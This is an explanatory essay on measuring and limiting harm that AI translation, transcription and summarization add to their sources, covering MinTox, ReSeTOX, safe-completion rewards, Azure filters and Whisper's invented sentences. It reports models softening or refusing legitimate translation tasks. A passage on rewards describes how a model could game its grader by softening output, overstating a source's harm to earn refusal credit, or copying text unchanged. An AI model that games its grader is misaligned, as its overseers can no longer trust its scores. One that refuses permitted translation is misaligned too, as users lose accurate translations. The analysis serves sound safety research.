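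### Barring words while the model translates

Filtering the data requires training the model again. MinTox, which Costa-jussà and colleagues published in 2024, works on a finished model. Translation models commonly use beam search, which builds several candidate translations piece by piece and keeps the most probable ones. MinTox adds these steps:

1. The model translates the sentence normally.
2. A word-list check looks for toxic words in the translation. If it finds none, the system delivers the translation.
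3. If it finds one, it checks the source. If the source also contains a toxic word, the system delivers the translation unchanged.
4. If the source is clean, the model searches again, discarding any candidate that contains the words found in step 2.

Checking the source first would give the same result, but checking the translation first saves work because most translations contain no listed words. In one test, the model translated "stocky" in "I'm a stocky girl" into Spanish as "estúpida" (stupid). With that word barred, it correctly produced "robusta".

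The replacement isn't always good. Costa-jussà and colleagues give Catalan examples in which the model dropped the description or produced nonsense, such as turning a "hearing-impaired girl" into a "herring" girl. In another, it replaced "idiota" with "burra", an insult the word list missed. In Russian, it kept an offensive noun but changed its grammatical case, which produced a form that wasn't on the list. MinTox doesn't check the second translation, so these substitutes reach the user.

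Step 3 also leaves a gap, because one toxic word in the source exempts the whole sentence. If someone writes "Tell that idiot I'm running late", the translation could add a string of obscenities and MinTox would not intervene. A stricter version, which the MinTox paper leaves for future work, would match each toxic word in the output to one in the source.

### Adjusting attention weights

García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-Jussà (2024), in *ReSeTOX*, proposed a method that doesn't bar any words. It changes the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word influences the choice of the next. When a classifier detects toxicity in a partial translation, ReSeTOX makes one small adjustment to the numbers behind these weights and scores the candidates again. The adjustment aims to reduce

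0.2 × toxicity + 0.8 × departure from the original word probabilities

The second term is meant to keep the translation faithful, but it compares the new translation with the model's first attempt, not with the source. If the model has confidently mistranslated a word, this term pulls the new translation back toward the mistake. That may help explain why García Gilabert and colleagues found that ReSeTOX worked better on toxic words the model had invented than on mistranslations. They recommended filtering the training data to address mistranslations.

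On average over 164 languages, ReSeTOX cut added toxicity by 57% and kept 99.5% of translation quality. The quality figure comes from ordinary sentences that had no real added toxicity to remove, so it mainly shows that the method leaves harmless text alone. On sentences that did have added toxicity, in six languages, the new translations were about 94% to 95% as similar in meaning to the source as the original translations were.

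Costa-jussà, who worked on both methods, later joined other colleagues in comparing them on the same translation model. BLEU in the table is another measure of overlap with a reference translation.

| | No intervention | ReSeTOX | MinTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added toxicity in template sentences about people | 0.407% | 0.232% | 0.030% |
| Added toxicity in ordinary sentences | 0.592% | 0.585% | 0.033% |
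| BLEU on ordinary sentences | 17.96 | 16.59 | 17.29 |

MinTox removed 92% of the added toxicity in the template sentences, compared with 43% for ReSeTOX, and lost less quality. But the same word lists were used to choose which words to bar and to measure the result, so toxic substitutes that the lists missed counted as successes. The 94% reduction in ordinary sentences is especially doubtful. García Gilabert and colleagues looked at translations of these sentences in six languages and found nine flags, all of them false. In such cases MinTox bars a harmless word and may make a good translation worse.

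MinTox doesn't intervene when the source is toxic, but ReSeTOX intervenes whenever the output is toxic, as Costa-jussà and colleagues pointed out. ReSeTOX therefore enforces an absolute limit and would try to soften a faithful translation of a death threat. The tests couldn't show this difference because their source sentences had no listed toxic words.

Newer systems may need these methods less. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a report on translation for 1,600 languages, measured added toxicity with a classifier instead of word lists. In 207 languages, the classifier flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations from every system tested, including the 2022 model from *No Language Left Behind*. The researchers warned that their test sentences might rarely trigger added toxicity, which may partly explain the low rates.

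### Rewarding a general-purpose model

Blocking offensive words works poorly for general-purpose models, which also summarize, edit and write code, and can add harm without using such words. Developers can instead build the limit into reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues described for GPT-5, the reward was

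helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A serious violation of the content policy gets a safety score of 0, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for it. Both graders receive the prompt as well as the answer. If the user has pasted in a text, the graders have the source and could judge the answer against it.

Whether they do depends on the policy. Yuan and colleagues sorted prompts by category, such as hate or illicit behavior, and described no separate rule for transformation tasks. Under their policy on wrongdoing, the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. For a translation, that test is closer to Anthropic's comparison with what is already available than to OpenAI's own transformation exception. The policy counts troubleshooting as help, so silently correcting a pasted bomb recipe should lower the score.

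A grader that enforced the input-relative limit would score faithfulness instead of helpfulness, and the absence of added harm instead of safety. The table uses invented scores to compare the two rewards for the threat that the forum moderator wanted translated.

| Answer | Helpfulness × safety of the output alone | Faithfulness × absence of added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful translation | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 |
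| Softened translation | 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70 | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 |
| Polite refusal | 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40 | 0.0 × 1.0 = 0.00 |
| Translation with an added slur | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

The first reward favors the softened version, the most misleading of the four, while the second favors the faithful one. For sources above a hard ceiling, the grader would need a separate rule that rewards an open refusal.

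The 0.7 for the softened translation is plausible because safe-completion training gives credit for partial help. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, an answer that only partly did the task, or offered a suitable alternative, could earn 3 out of 4 for helpfulness. This makes sense for open questions. In a controlled comparison, human reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful than a refusal-trained one 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time, with similar safety. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. In translation, however, a safer alternative to a faithful version is usually inaccurate.

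### What the reward can teach by mistake

Even a grader that compares both texts can train a model to make mistakes if it detects some errors more reliably than others. Suppose it catches 90% of added insults but only 30% of missing ones. When a Spanish word could mean either "annoying" or something much ruder, the model scores better on average by choosing "annoying", so it learns to soften translations. The developer can counter this by including harsh sources in the training data and penalizing omissions as heavily as additions. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a method, with human review, for preserving harmful expressions when translating Singapore's colloquial English. It reports that implied or context-dependent toxicity is hard to detect and may be lost in translation.

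Training can also teach a model to overstate how harmful the source is. Suppose a user asks for a translation of "I'll kill you if you're late again", a joke between friends. A harsher source raises the limit on the output, so if the grader relies on the model's own description of the message, a model that calls it a death threat can produce a harsher translation without penalty. If the grader also rewards refusals when the source exceeds a hard ceiling, the model can earn that reward by exaggerating borderline material instead of attempting a difficult task. Scoring the source separately, before the grader reads the model's answer, removes most of this incentive.

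The third risk is copying. An output identical to its source adds no harm and omits nothing, so a grader that checks only for those two faults might give it full marks. A model could return a paragraph unchanged when asked for a paraphrase, or leave difficult words untranslated. ReSeTOX left a word untranslated when it rendered "redneck husbands" in French as "les maris redneck". Copying is sometimes correct, as with names, so the grader has to check whether the model did the task instead of penalizing every shared word.

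Nobody appears to have measured how often input-relative rewards cause these problems in general-purpose models. There is more evidence on ordinary translation training. In *Translate, then Detect*, the training that reduced Llama 3.1's refusals also made toxicity detection more accurate in 11 of 17 languages. But such training only teaches the model to translate, with no explicit penalty for adding harm.

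### Filters that score the prompt and answer separately

Even if a model follows an input-relative rule, its translation may not reach the user, because a separate filter may apply an absolute limit. Microsoft documents such a filter for its Azure service, through which businesses use models from OpenAI and others. The details here are from November 2025 and may have changed since.

The filter runs both the prompt and the answer through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Each classifier rates the text as safe, low, medium or high. Customers choose which levels to block, with separate settings for prompts and answers. If the prompt reaches a blocked level, the service returns an error. If the answer does, the service normally withholds it. The filter never compares the prompt's level with the answer's.

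The table shows what happens to four invented translation requests if a customer blocks medium and high in both places.

| Request | Level of prompt | Level of answer | Microsoft's filter | Input-relative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb threat, translated faithfully | High | High | Blocks the prompt | Deliver |
| A polite note, with "you are so stupid" added | Safe | Low | Delivers | Withhold |
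| A rude note, with a threat added | Low | Medium | Blocks the answer | Withhold |
| A threat that the classifier underrates in Zulu, translated faithfully | Low | Medium | Blocks the answer | Deliver |

The filter gets only the third case right, and even there it doesn't detect that the model added anything. The fourth case is realistic because Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

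The filter has no setting that allows violence in an answer only when the source already contains it. To deliver the bomb threat, the customer would have to stop blocking high-level violence in both prompts and answers, and Microsoft must approve turning the filter off. The service would then also deliver a threat that the model invented.

Some details make the results less predictable. If an application displays the answer as the model writes it, the filter may cut the answer off partway through, so a user could receive a ransom demand without the threat that follows. The filter doesn't apply to audio models such as Whisper, so the service might transcribe a threatening voicemail but refuse to translate the transcript. Requests for encoded output are among the warning signs used by an optional detector for attacks on the model, although encoding is one of the tasks OpenAI's exception permitted.

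Approved customers can set the filter to label content without blocking it. Their own software could then withhold any answer labeled higher than its source in any category, while still blocking the most serious material outright. This would let the bomb threat through and withhold the added insult, but it would still block the Zulu translation. Like any comparison of labels, it would also miss an increase in harm too small to change the label. For example, Microsoft rates a claim that old people shouldn't be hired as medium, the same level as mocking a group, so a translation that added mockery to that claim could pass.

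## Translation and speech transcription

On October 15, 2017, a Palestinian man posted a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and he was arrested over the mistranslation.

According to Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed only that they had mistakenly arrested a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and then released him. The other details come from the newspaper Haaretz, whose report police would neither confirm nor deny. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) also says that the officers relied on an automatic translation. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *"Good morning"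 considered dangerous*, quotes Haaretz as reporting that no Arabic-speaking officer read the text before the arrest.

A limit per category would have blocked this translation, since a greeting scores about 0 for threats and an order to attack scores much higher. An absolute limit might have blocked it too, but it would also block translations of real threats, which police need to read.

### The 2022 study of 164 languages

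The 2022 study by Costa-jussà and colleagues shows which languages and groups of people such additions affect most. Its English sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", described people along 13 demographic axes, including ability, race and gender. Depending on the language, 0% to 5% of translations contained added toxicity.

The rate exceeded 2% in six languages: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. All except Tswana and Indonesian had little public training data. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 of the 164 languages.

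The subject of the sentence mattered as well. These four axes had the highest rates across all languages:

| Axis | Translations with added toxicity |
|---|---|
| Nonsense words, such as "blicket" | 3.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 1.5% |
| Gender and sex | 0.7% |
| Ability | 0.4% |

The model often translated "queer", "gay" and "lesbian" with toxic words. Costa-jussà and colleagues note that each description appeared in about 780 sentences on average. "Queer" had 374 toxic mistranslations in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French, 201 in Basque and 24 in Catalan. A user writing about their own life could therefore receive an insult in one language and an acceptable translation in another.

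Some of the source sentences were already hostile. Templates such as "I think disabled parents are the worst" were the most likely to produce toxic translations, although templates expressing love also had high rates. The hostile sentences scored 0 in English because they contained no term on the English word list. In Yoruba and Luo, most of the toxic words traced back to the template, nearly always to "worst". A human judge would probably have scored those sources above 0, so some of the toxicity that translation appeared to add was already in the source.

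The researchers looked for two causes of toxic translations. The model could mistranslate a harmless word, or it could invent a word with little basis in the source. To find unstable translations, they changed only the noun, such as from "parent" to "child", and checked whether the translation of the description changed. Translations that were both unstable and weakly influenced by the source were toxic 0.60% of the time, compared with 0.30% overall. They made up 11% of all translations and 22% of the toxic ones. This supports the idea that invention contributes to toxicity, but a filter that flagged only these translations would miss more than three-quarters of the toxic ones.

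A larger model didn't solve the problem. The main model's average rate was 0.36%, compared with 0.38% for a version less than a fifth of its size. Unlike the smaller model, the larger one often gave toxic translations of the nonsense word "doff", perhaps because the word resembles "dof", South African slang for "stupid".

### Measurements of newer translators

*Omnilingual MT* compared the 2022 model with newer systems, including Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model. Its check is close to a working input-relative limit:

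1. A classifier scores the source and the translation on a log-odds scale.
2. The check subtracts the average score of harmless, professionally written sentences in each language, to correct for a classifier that is stricter in some languages.
3. It flags the translation if the score rises by more than it does in about 95% of professional translations between the same two languages, and if the classifier also puts the probability of toxicity above 20%.

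The last condition is necessary because a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.3% is as large on the log-odds scale as a rise from 25% to 50%, but only the second rise is worrying.

| System | Flagged when translating into English | Flagged when translating from English |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 model from *No Language Left Behind* | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| *Omnilingual MT*, dedicated translation design | 0.69% | 0.04% |
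| *Omnilingual MT*, language-model design | 0.52% | 0.06% |

These rates are so low that false alarms could account for all of them. The threshold in step 3 comes from professional translations, so its baseline is a competent translation. But *Omnilingual MT* calculated the language correction from harmless sentences only, so the correction may be too small for toxic text, just as a fixed correction would be too small for Perspective's German scores.

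Scores can vary considerably on harsher material. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) reports an experiment in which five language models labelled about 4,500 Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original and then in each model's own English translation. The label changed for 15.9% of posts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most consistent model, and for 31.6% with Qwen 2.5, the least consistent.

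The researchers focused on posts that a model labeled normal in Urdu but harmful in English. These made up between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts, with a median of 4.3%. A filter that compared the labels would flag every one of these translations as adding harm. At the median rate, a platform translating 10,000 comparable Urdu posts would get 430 of these flags, even if every translation were faithful.

But some of the translations may not have been faithful. Kara-Isitt and colleagues retested three of the models on 125 posts, using English translations from two outside systems, the 2022 Meta model and Google Translate. The labels for the two versions agreed only 77% to 86% of the time. The label changes therefore mix classifier errors with changes of meaning, and a filter that receives only the labels can't distinguish the two.

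### Softening by people and by models

Human translators often soften offensive language in entertainment on purpose. *Subtitling strategies of swear words in the stand up comedy Mo Amer* (2025) examined the Arabic subtitles for 174 swear words. The subtitlers used a euphemism for 44% of them and never used an Arabic swear word. *Translating vulgar language in video game localization* (Zhao, Chersoni and colleagues, 2025) found that the English version of the Chinese game *Black Myth: Wukong* was less offensive overall than the original.

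Models don't always remove taboo language when professional subtitlers do. In *A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations*, a study of two films, the professional subtitlers most often deleted taboo expressions, while ChatGPT most often kept them taboo. The baseline therefore depends on which professional translations are used to set it. Suppose a line scores 0.6 for profanity in English and 0.1 in the official subtitles. If those subtitles set the baseline, a faithful translation that scores 0.6 appears to add a lot of harm. Translations made for courts or for content moderation would be a better reference.

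Other models do soften text without being asked. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) tested models on social media posts from four datasets whose human translators had all been instructed to keep open profanity. Gemma 2 tended to choose milder words. It translated a French post's vulgar complaint about a pain-in-the-ass awakening as "rough awakening". When told to follow the dataset's guidelines, it wrote "shitty wake-up".

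Softening can be hard to detect with standard quality measures. COMET, which scores a translation by comparing it with the source and a human reference, gave the polite version of that sentence 72.7 out of 100 and the vulgar one 73.0. The researchers regard differences below 0.5 as too small to matter. A minimum COMET score meant to enforce faithfulness could easily let both versions through.

Back-translation can miss softening too. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* used GPT-4o mini to translate Singapore's colloquial English into three languages. The table gives average human ratings of how well 200 translations, and 20 reference translations chosen with human help, conveyed meaning and tone. The last column shows how similar the model's translations of those 20 sentences were to the originals when translated back.

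| Target language | Model's rating (1 to 5) | Reference rating (1 to 5) | Similarity after back-translation (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.83 | 4.07 | 77.1 |
| Malay | 4.09 | 4.08 | 80.1 |
| Tamil | 2.49 | 3.30 | 80.5 |

Tamil had the highest similarity but by far the lowest human rating. Annotators found many Tamil translations too polite or emotionally flat, even when the meaning was right. A back-translation may restore the coarse tone that the Tamil lost, because the model can produce colloquial Singlish. Only two people rated the Tamil, though, and *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting* reports that they gave consistently low scores.

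Telling a model not to soften its translations doesn't always work and can cause other problems. In tests by Nishimwe and colleagues, such instructions sometimes made Gemma invent swear words, which replaced softening with added toxicity. When Llama 3.1 was told to preserve profanity, its refusal rate rose from 3% or less to as much as 8% on two of the datasets. The instructions had little effect on Tower, a model trained for translation. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

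A model's behavior can also change between versions. *Lost* (2026), a conference talk, compared how Google Translate and Gemini handled hate speech in film subtitles translated from English into Italian. Google Translate kept it at full strength. Early versions of Gemini deflected or neutralized it, and the latest versions refused to finish the task. The study was qualitative and gave no rates, but it suggests that after an update, a service built on such a model could switch from softening hate speech to refusing the task, which a moderator would at least be able to see.

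### Insults without an equal, and slurs that aren't insults

Some softening is unavoidable because languages don't have matching sets of insults. Singlish borrows slang from Hokkien and Malay, and much of it has no direct Tamil equivalent. Even the Tamil reference translations scored only 3.30.

Suppose an insult scores 0.40 and the target language has only two candidates, one scoring 0.25 and the other 0.55. With a margin of 0.1, an input-relative limit allows scores up to 0.50, so it permits the weaker word and blocks the stronger one, though both are equally far from the original. Over a long text, these choices make the author sound milder. A two-sided limit with the same margin would block both words and leave the translator without a candidate. The practical solution is to choose the closer word in context and add a note about its strength.

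Self-censored words cause a related problem. The guidelines for three of the four datasets that Nishimwe and colleagues studied required translators to spell out words such as "f*ck" in full. Exact word-list matching misses the censored word in the source but detects the full word in the translation, so it counts a translation that follows the guidelines as added toxicity.

The same word can also be an insult from one person and a term of pride from another. Costa-jussà and colleagues found "queer" translated into Spanish or Catalan as "marica", which they described as related in meaning but very different in toxicity. A check based on a word list misses that change if the list includes "queer" as a slur, because both texts then contain a toxic word.

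*Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate slurs, defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or shared identity within the community that has reclaimed the word. Its detailed prompt told the model to assume that the text's author belonged to that community. A translation filter can't safely assume this, and the text often doesn't show whether it's true. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that reclaimed slurs differ in their history, social function and dependence on the author's identity, and concluded that a moderation system designed for one may fail on another. Adding a single "reclaimed" category to the harm score therefore can't solve the problem.

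Quoted slurs are easier in principle. If someone reports, "My supervisor called me a ___ in front of the whole team", the translation must contain a slur of about the same force, because the complaint is about the slur. A limit per element allows this, since the slur in the output matches the one in the source. A word-list method works only if the lists for both languages contain the word. If the source list lacks it, MinTox would treat the slur as added and search for a translation without it, and human resources might read that the supervisor had been "rude".

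### A missing "not"

Most of the methods above look for offensive language, but a translation can be far more dangerous without any. Suppose a leaflet for a painkiller reads, "Do not take more than two tablets in 24 hours. Do not drink alcohol with this medicine." Two faulty translations might read:

- "Take more than two tablets in 24 hours. Do not drink alcohol with this medicine."
- "Do not take more than two tablets in 24 hours."

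The first translation drops the "not", so a patient who follows it would take an overdose. Word lists and toxicity classifiers would probably score both it and the original 0. A per-element limit can catch the error, provided the checker compares whole instructions and treats medical advice as a category of harm.

The second translation passes even that check because it contains no harmful statement and adds nothing to the source. It is dangerous because it leaves out a warning, and an input-relative limit covers only harm that the output contains. The faithfulness requirement has to cover such omissions, and this one could easily go unnoticed in a score averaged over the whole leaflet.

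For medical text, a developer could list every dose, prohibition and warning in the source and require a match for each in the output. This reverses the usual check for added harm, which starts with the output and looks for a match in the source.

### Threats in evidence and asylum files

Omissions and euphemisms also matter when someone must decide how serious a threat was. Suppose an asylum applicant submits a text message that says, "We slaughtered your brother and we will slaughter you." The model translates it as, "Your brother has died, and you may face the same fate." The limit allows this translation because its threat score is lower than the original's. The official who reads it does not learn that the sender claimed to have killed the brother, or that the same people intend to kill the applicant.

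The translation could also damage the applicant's credibility. If the applicant describes the message accurately in an interview, their account will appear to conflict with the file. Nobody is likely to suspect the translation, because it reads like an ordinary, fluent sentence.

The opposite error is just as serious in a criminal case. If a defendant wrote "You'll regret this" and the translation reads "You'll pay for this with your life", the error creates evidence of a death threat. An input-relative limit protects the defendant but not the asylum applicant, whereas a two-sided limit on the threat score would help both.

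A model used for legal work should follow the same rule as human interpreters and neither strengthen nor soften the message. The file should also keep the original beside the translation so that a lawyer can have someone compare the two.

### Propaganda in new languages

Propaganda presents the opposite problem, because an accurate translation causes the damage. A faithful translation of a recruitment speech passes an input-relative limit, even though it reaches the new readers included in the earlier readership formula.

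Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, listed automated translation among extremist groups' likely uses of generative AI in *Early Terrorist Experimentation with Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It warned that content translated into many languages could overwhelm moderation that depends on people who read those languages. At the time, it described the groups' use of such tools as experimental. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported in *Militant groups are experimenting with AI, and the risks are expected to grow* that the Islamic State group had used AI to translate messages quickly into multiple languages, citing researchers at SITE Intelligence Group, a firm that tracks extremists.

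Neither report shows how many more people the groups recruited because of the translations, or how many translations they would have produced without AI. Volunteers translated propaganda long before language models, as the Mehanna case shows. The main change is probably that groups can translate faster and into more languages, since they no longer need a volunteer for each one.

A stricter margin wouldn't help, because even a margin of zero allows a faithful translation. Developers can refuse to translate official propaganda whatever its source, which is an absolute limit, but then journalists, researchers and moderators can't use the model to read it. Developers could also check the pattern of requests. A moderator usually translates many different texts into one language, while a propagandist is more likely to translate one text into many languages. An account that requests the same recruitment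 speech in 15 languages should be reviewed, even if each translation would be allowed on its own. This check has to run outside the model, across conversations, and a careful group could evade it by using several accounts.

### When the source is sound

Transcription adds a difficulty that written translation doesn't have. The source is a recording, and most harm classifiers read text, so a developer usually has to turn the recording into text before scoring it. If the same system produces both this text and the output, the comparison is circular. The source gets the output's own score, and the limit becomes

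h(y) ≤ h(y) + e

which is true of every possible output. A model could invent a confession to murder and still pass.

A second, independent speech recognizer can avoid this circularity by providing another transcript for comparison. If one transcript contains a threat and the other doesn't, a person can listen to that part of the recording. Two different systems are unlikely to produce the same made-up sentence, although both may get the same mumbled word wrong. The check also produces false alarms whenever the second recognizer misses something the speaker really said. Classifiers that score the audio directly don't need the extra transcript, but the developer then has to compare an audio score with a text score, much as Hao and colleagues had to compare images with prompts.

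All of these checks require the recording. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things no one ever said* (2024), Burke and Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that Nabla's medical transcription tool, which is based on OpenAI's Whisper, deleted the original audio for data safety reasons. Deleting it protects patients' privacy, but afterward nobody can establish whether a harmful sentence came from the doctor, the patient or the software.

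### Sentences that Whisper invented

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper's transcriptions included things nobody had said. In 2023, they ran it on recordings of people with aphasia, a disorder that impairs speech, and a control group without it. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio.

The researchers judged that 38% of these inventions included explicit harms, or about 4 harmful inventions per 1,000 transcriptions. In one example, a speaker said a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. In another, it added that the women a speaker had mentioned were Black.

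The two examples call for different checks. A violence classifier would probably flag the killings, but the remark about race contains nothing offensive. It is harmful because it is false, for instance in a witness statement. The researchers counted such false associations as harms, along with invented text that implied a false authority. A filter for toxic language would therefore catch only some of the 38%.

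Whisper invented text more often for people whose recordings had longer stretches without speech, which are common in aphasia. The 1% rate may therefore not apply to other recordings. A transcript of a fluent newsreader would probably contain less invented text, and one of a frightened caller who pauses often might contain more.

Later work has focused on those silent stretches. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) tested a newer version of Whisper on sounds without speech, such as street noise. The correct transcript is empty, so any word the model writes is invented. The paper traced more than 75% of these inventions to 3 of the 20 attention heads (components that determine which earlier information affects the next word) in one part of the model. Retraining those three heads cut inventions on non-speech sounds by over 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. The result is encouraging,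 but it doesn't show how the model behaves when a speaker pauses mid-sentence.

OpenAI also reported lower word error rates for the speech models it released in March 2025. That measure counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, so it reveals little about whether a model occasionally invents text. If a model invents an eight-word confession in a 1,000-word interview, the error rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, less than it would from a few dozen harmless slips.

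### Captions on children's videos

Misheard words, like invented ones, can add harm. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *"Beach" to "Bitch"*, found that well-known speech recognition systems produced highly unsuitable words when transcribing YouTube videos for children. Besides the error in the title, "corn" became "porn".

Simonite (2022) reported in Wired's *YouTube's Captions Insert Explicit Language in Kids' Videos* that the researchers examined more than 7,000 videos from 24 popular children's channels. Captions in 40% of the videos contained a word from a list of 1,300 taboo terms, and about 1% contained one of 16 especially unsuitable words. The 40% figure is an absolute measure because it counts listed words whether or not someone said them. The 1% figure is a better guide to added harm because presenters on these channels are unlikely to use such words.

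The systems often made these errors with high confidence, so a filter that checked only uncertain words would miss many of them. The researchers showed that a language model could correct some of them from context. For example, "beach" is much more likely than the alternative after "let's build a sandcastle on the".

That correction works because the speaker is probably talking to children. The same bias toward the more likely, more innocent word could soften the transcript of real abuse. If a man shouts an obscenity at his partner and the audio is poor, a model with this bias may write something harmless, and the transcript could then mislead a court. A developer should set the bias according to the type of recording, and keep the uncorrected transcript for anything that may serve as evidence.

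### Profanity masking

Many transcription services hide unsuitable words. YouTube's automatic captions replace potentially inappropriate words with a blank in brackets by default. Google's speech recognition service for developers has an optional filter that keeps the first letter of each filtered word and replaces the rest with asterisks. Microsoft's service masks profanity by default, but developers can choose to delete the words or show them in full.

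Masking a word never raises the harm score, so it passes an input-relative limit. Masking softens the text, but more honestly than a euphemism does, because readers can see that something is missing, and "You are a ___" at least suggests an insult. Deleting the word without a mark is worse because the result, "You are a", looks like a recording that cut out.

How much a mask hides depends on its form. A first letter followed by an asterisk for each missing letter usually identifies a common swear word. A plain blank could stand for a mild curse or a racist slur, and a school investigating harassment would need to know which. Masked captions also give deaf viewers less information than hearing viewers get from the sound. Masking doesn't remove threats made in ordinary words, such as "I'll be at the gate on Friday".

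Masking can make a recognition error look like something the speaker did. If the software mishears "beach" in a children's video as an obscenity and masks it, viewers see a blank and may assume that the presenter swore. A word list can't detect this false implication because the obscene word is no longer in the text.

A service can avoid most of these problems by storing the full transcript and masking words only when it displays the text. Then a parent can watch with blanks while an investigator reads every word. This is especially important when the transcript will be translated, because a translation model that receives only a blank must either copy it or guess the missing word. If it guesses a slur where the speaker used a mild curse, it adds harm that a comparison with the original recording would have revealed.

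## Summarization and paraphrase

Unlike a good translation, a summary of a 40-page report has to leave out most of the source. The model selects which facts to keep, puts them together and writes the text that connects them. A summary can therefore do more harm than its source, even if every fact comes from the source and no sentence is harmful by itself. It can combine scattered facts into something usable for harm, omit the warnings that made the source safe, or present a quoted accusation as fact.

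### Gathering scattered facts

Suppose a user pastes in ten years of a village newsletter and asks what it contains about the Halloran family. One issue mentions that they live in the last cottage on Mill Lane, another thanks Mr. Halloran for bringing his antique clocks to the summer fair, and a third reports that the family spends every August in Portugal. The model answers, "The Hallorans live in the last cottage on Mill Lane, own a collection of antique clocks and go away every August."

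This answer passes a per-element limit because each fact matches something in the newsletter. OpenAI's 2025 exception would probably have allowed it too, since the answer contains only material from the user. But a burglar would find this one-sentence answer much more useful than ten years of newsletters.

Governments have a similar problem with secrets. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for classifying US national security information, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not (section 1.7(e)). That association must also meet the usual standards for classification, which include damage to national security that an official can identify or describe.

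The order's ordinary rule for summaries resembles an input-relative limit. People who summarize classified documents carry over the markings from the sources rather than deciding afresh how secret the summary is. If the sources stay classified for different periods, they use the longest. The compilation rule covers the exception, a document more sensitive than anything that went into it.

A developer could adapt the compilation rule by splitting the source into passages x_1 to x_n and using the most harmful passage as the baseline:

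h(y) ≤ max(h(x_1), …, h(x_n)) + e

If no issue of the newsletter scores above 0.05 for privacy harm and the margin is 0.1, the sentence about the Hallorans may score at most 0.15. A score of 0.45 would exceed the limit. Using the whole archive as the baseline could miss the problem, because a careful scorer might find the same three facts there and give the archive 0.45 as well.

One objection to the compilation rule is that if several items together reveal a secret, officials should have classified at least one of them. A government can do that with its own documents, but a model can't remove the Hallorans' holidays from an old newsletter, so it can only check the combination.

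A more serious difficulty is that most useful summaries reveal new associations. A summary of medical records might mention a new drug alongside a rash that appeared a week later, although no single note connected them. Whether to allow the summary then depends almost entirely on whether the association is harmful enough, and a vague standard encourages applying the limit too often. Harper argues in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that agencies routinely keep secrets because they lack objective standards. A privacy filter with an equally vague standard might block biographies and local histories.

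Bostrom explains in *Information Hazards* (2011) why gathering facts can be harmful even when they are all public. Someone who wants to cause damage has to search through many possible methods, and drawing attention to the most effective ones shortens the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. A model creates one if it reduces a 300-page report on railway failures to the four faults that stop the most trains.

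Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to hide an idea can make it look more valuable. This complicates the advice that a model should mark what it leaves out. If the summary of the railway report includes a note that the most disruptive fault is missing, a user who has the full report knows what to look for.

### Dropping warnings

Bostrom's account covers only true information. A summary can also cause harm by misleading its readers, for example by leaving out a precaution.

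Suppose a cookbook tells readers to soak dried kidney beans overnight, boil them hard for ten minutes and then put them in a slow cooker for six hours. It warns that beans cooked without boiling first can cause severe vomiting. A model shortens this to "Soak the beans overnight, then slow-cook them for six hours." Both instructions come from the cookbook, but a reader who follows them may get sick.

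As with the painkiller leaflet that lost its warning about alcohol, neither a toxicity classifier nor a per-element limit would catch this error. A scorer that estimated what would happen to someone who followed the text could catch it, because the summary is more dangerous than the recipe. But the scorer would need information about kidney beans or a way to detect that the source contained a warning.

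The best evidence on omissions comes from medicine. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two OpenAI models from 2023 summarized doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits. Two doctors in training checked each summary against the note. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one error of each type.

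| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out relevant information | 50% | 47% |
| Invented information | 64% | 42% |
| Misreported information | 36% | 10% |
| No errors | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4 invented and misreported information much less often than GPT-3.5 but left out relevant information almost as often. One reason may be that its summaries were shorter, with a median of 235 words compared with about 370. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included an instruction not to add anything that wasn't in the note but no instruction about omissions.

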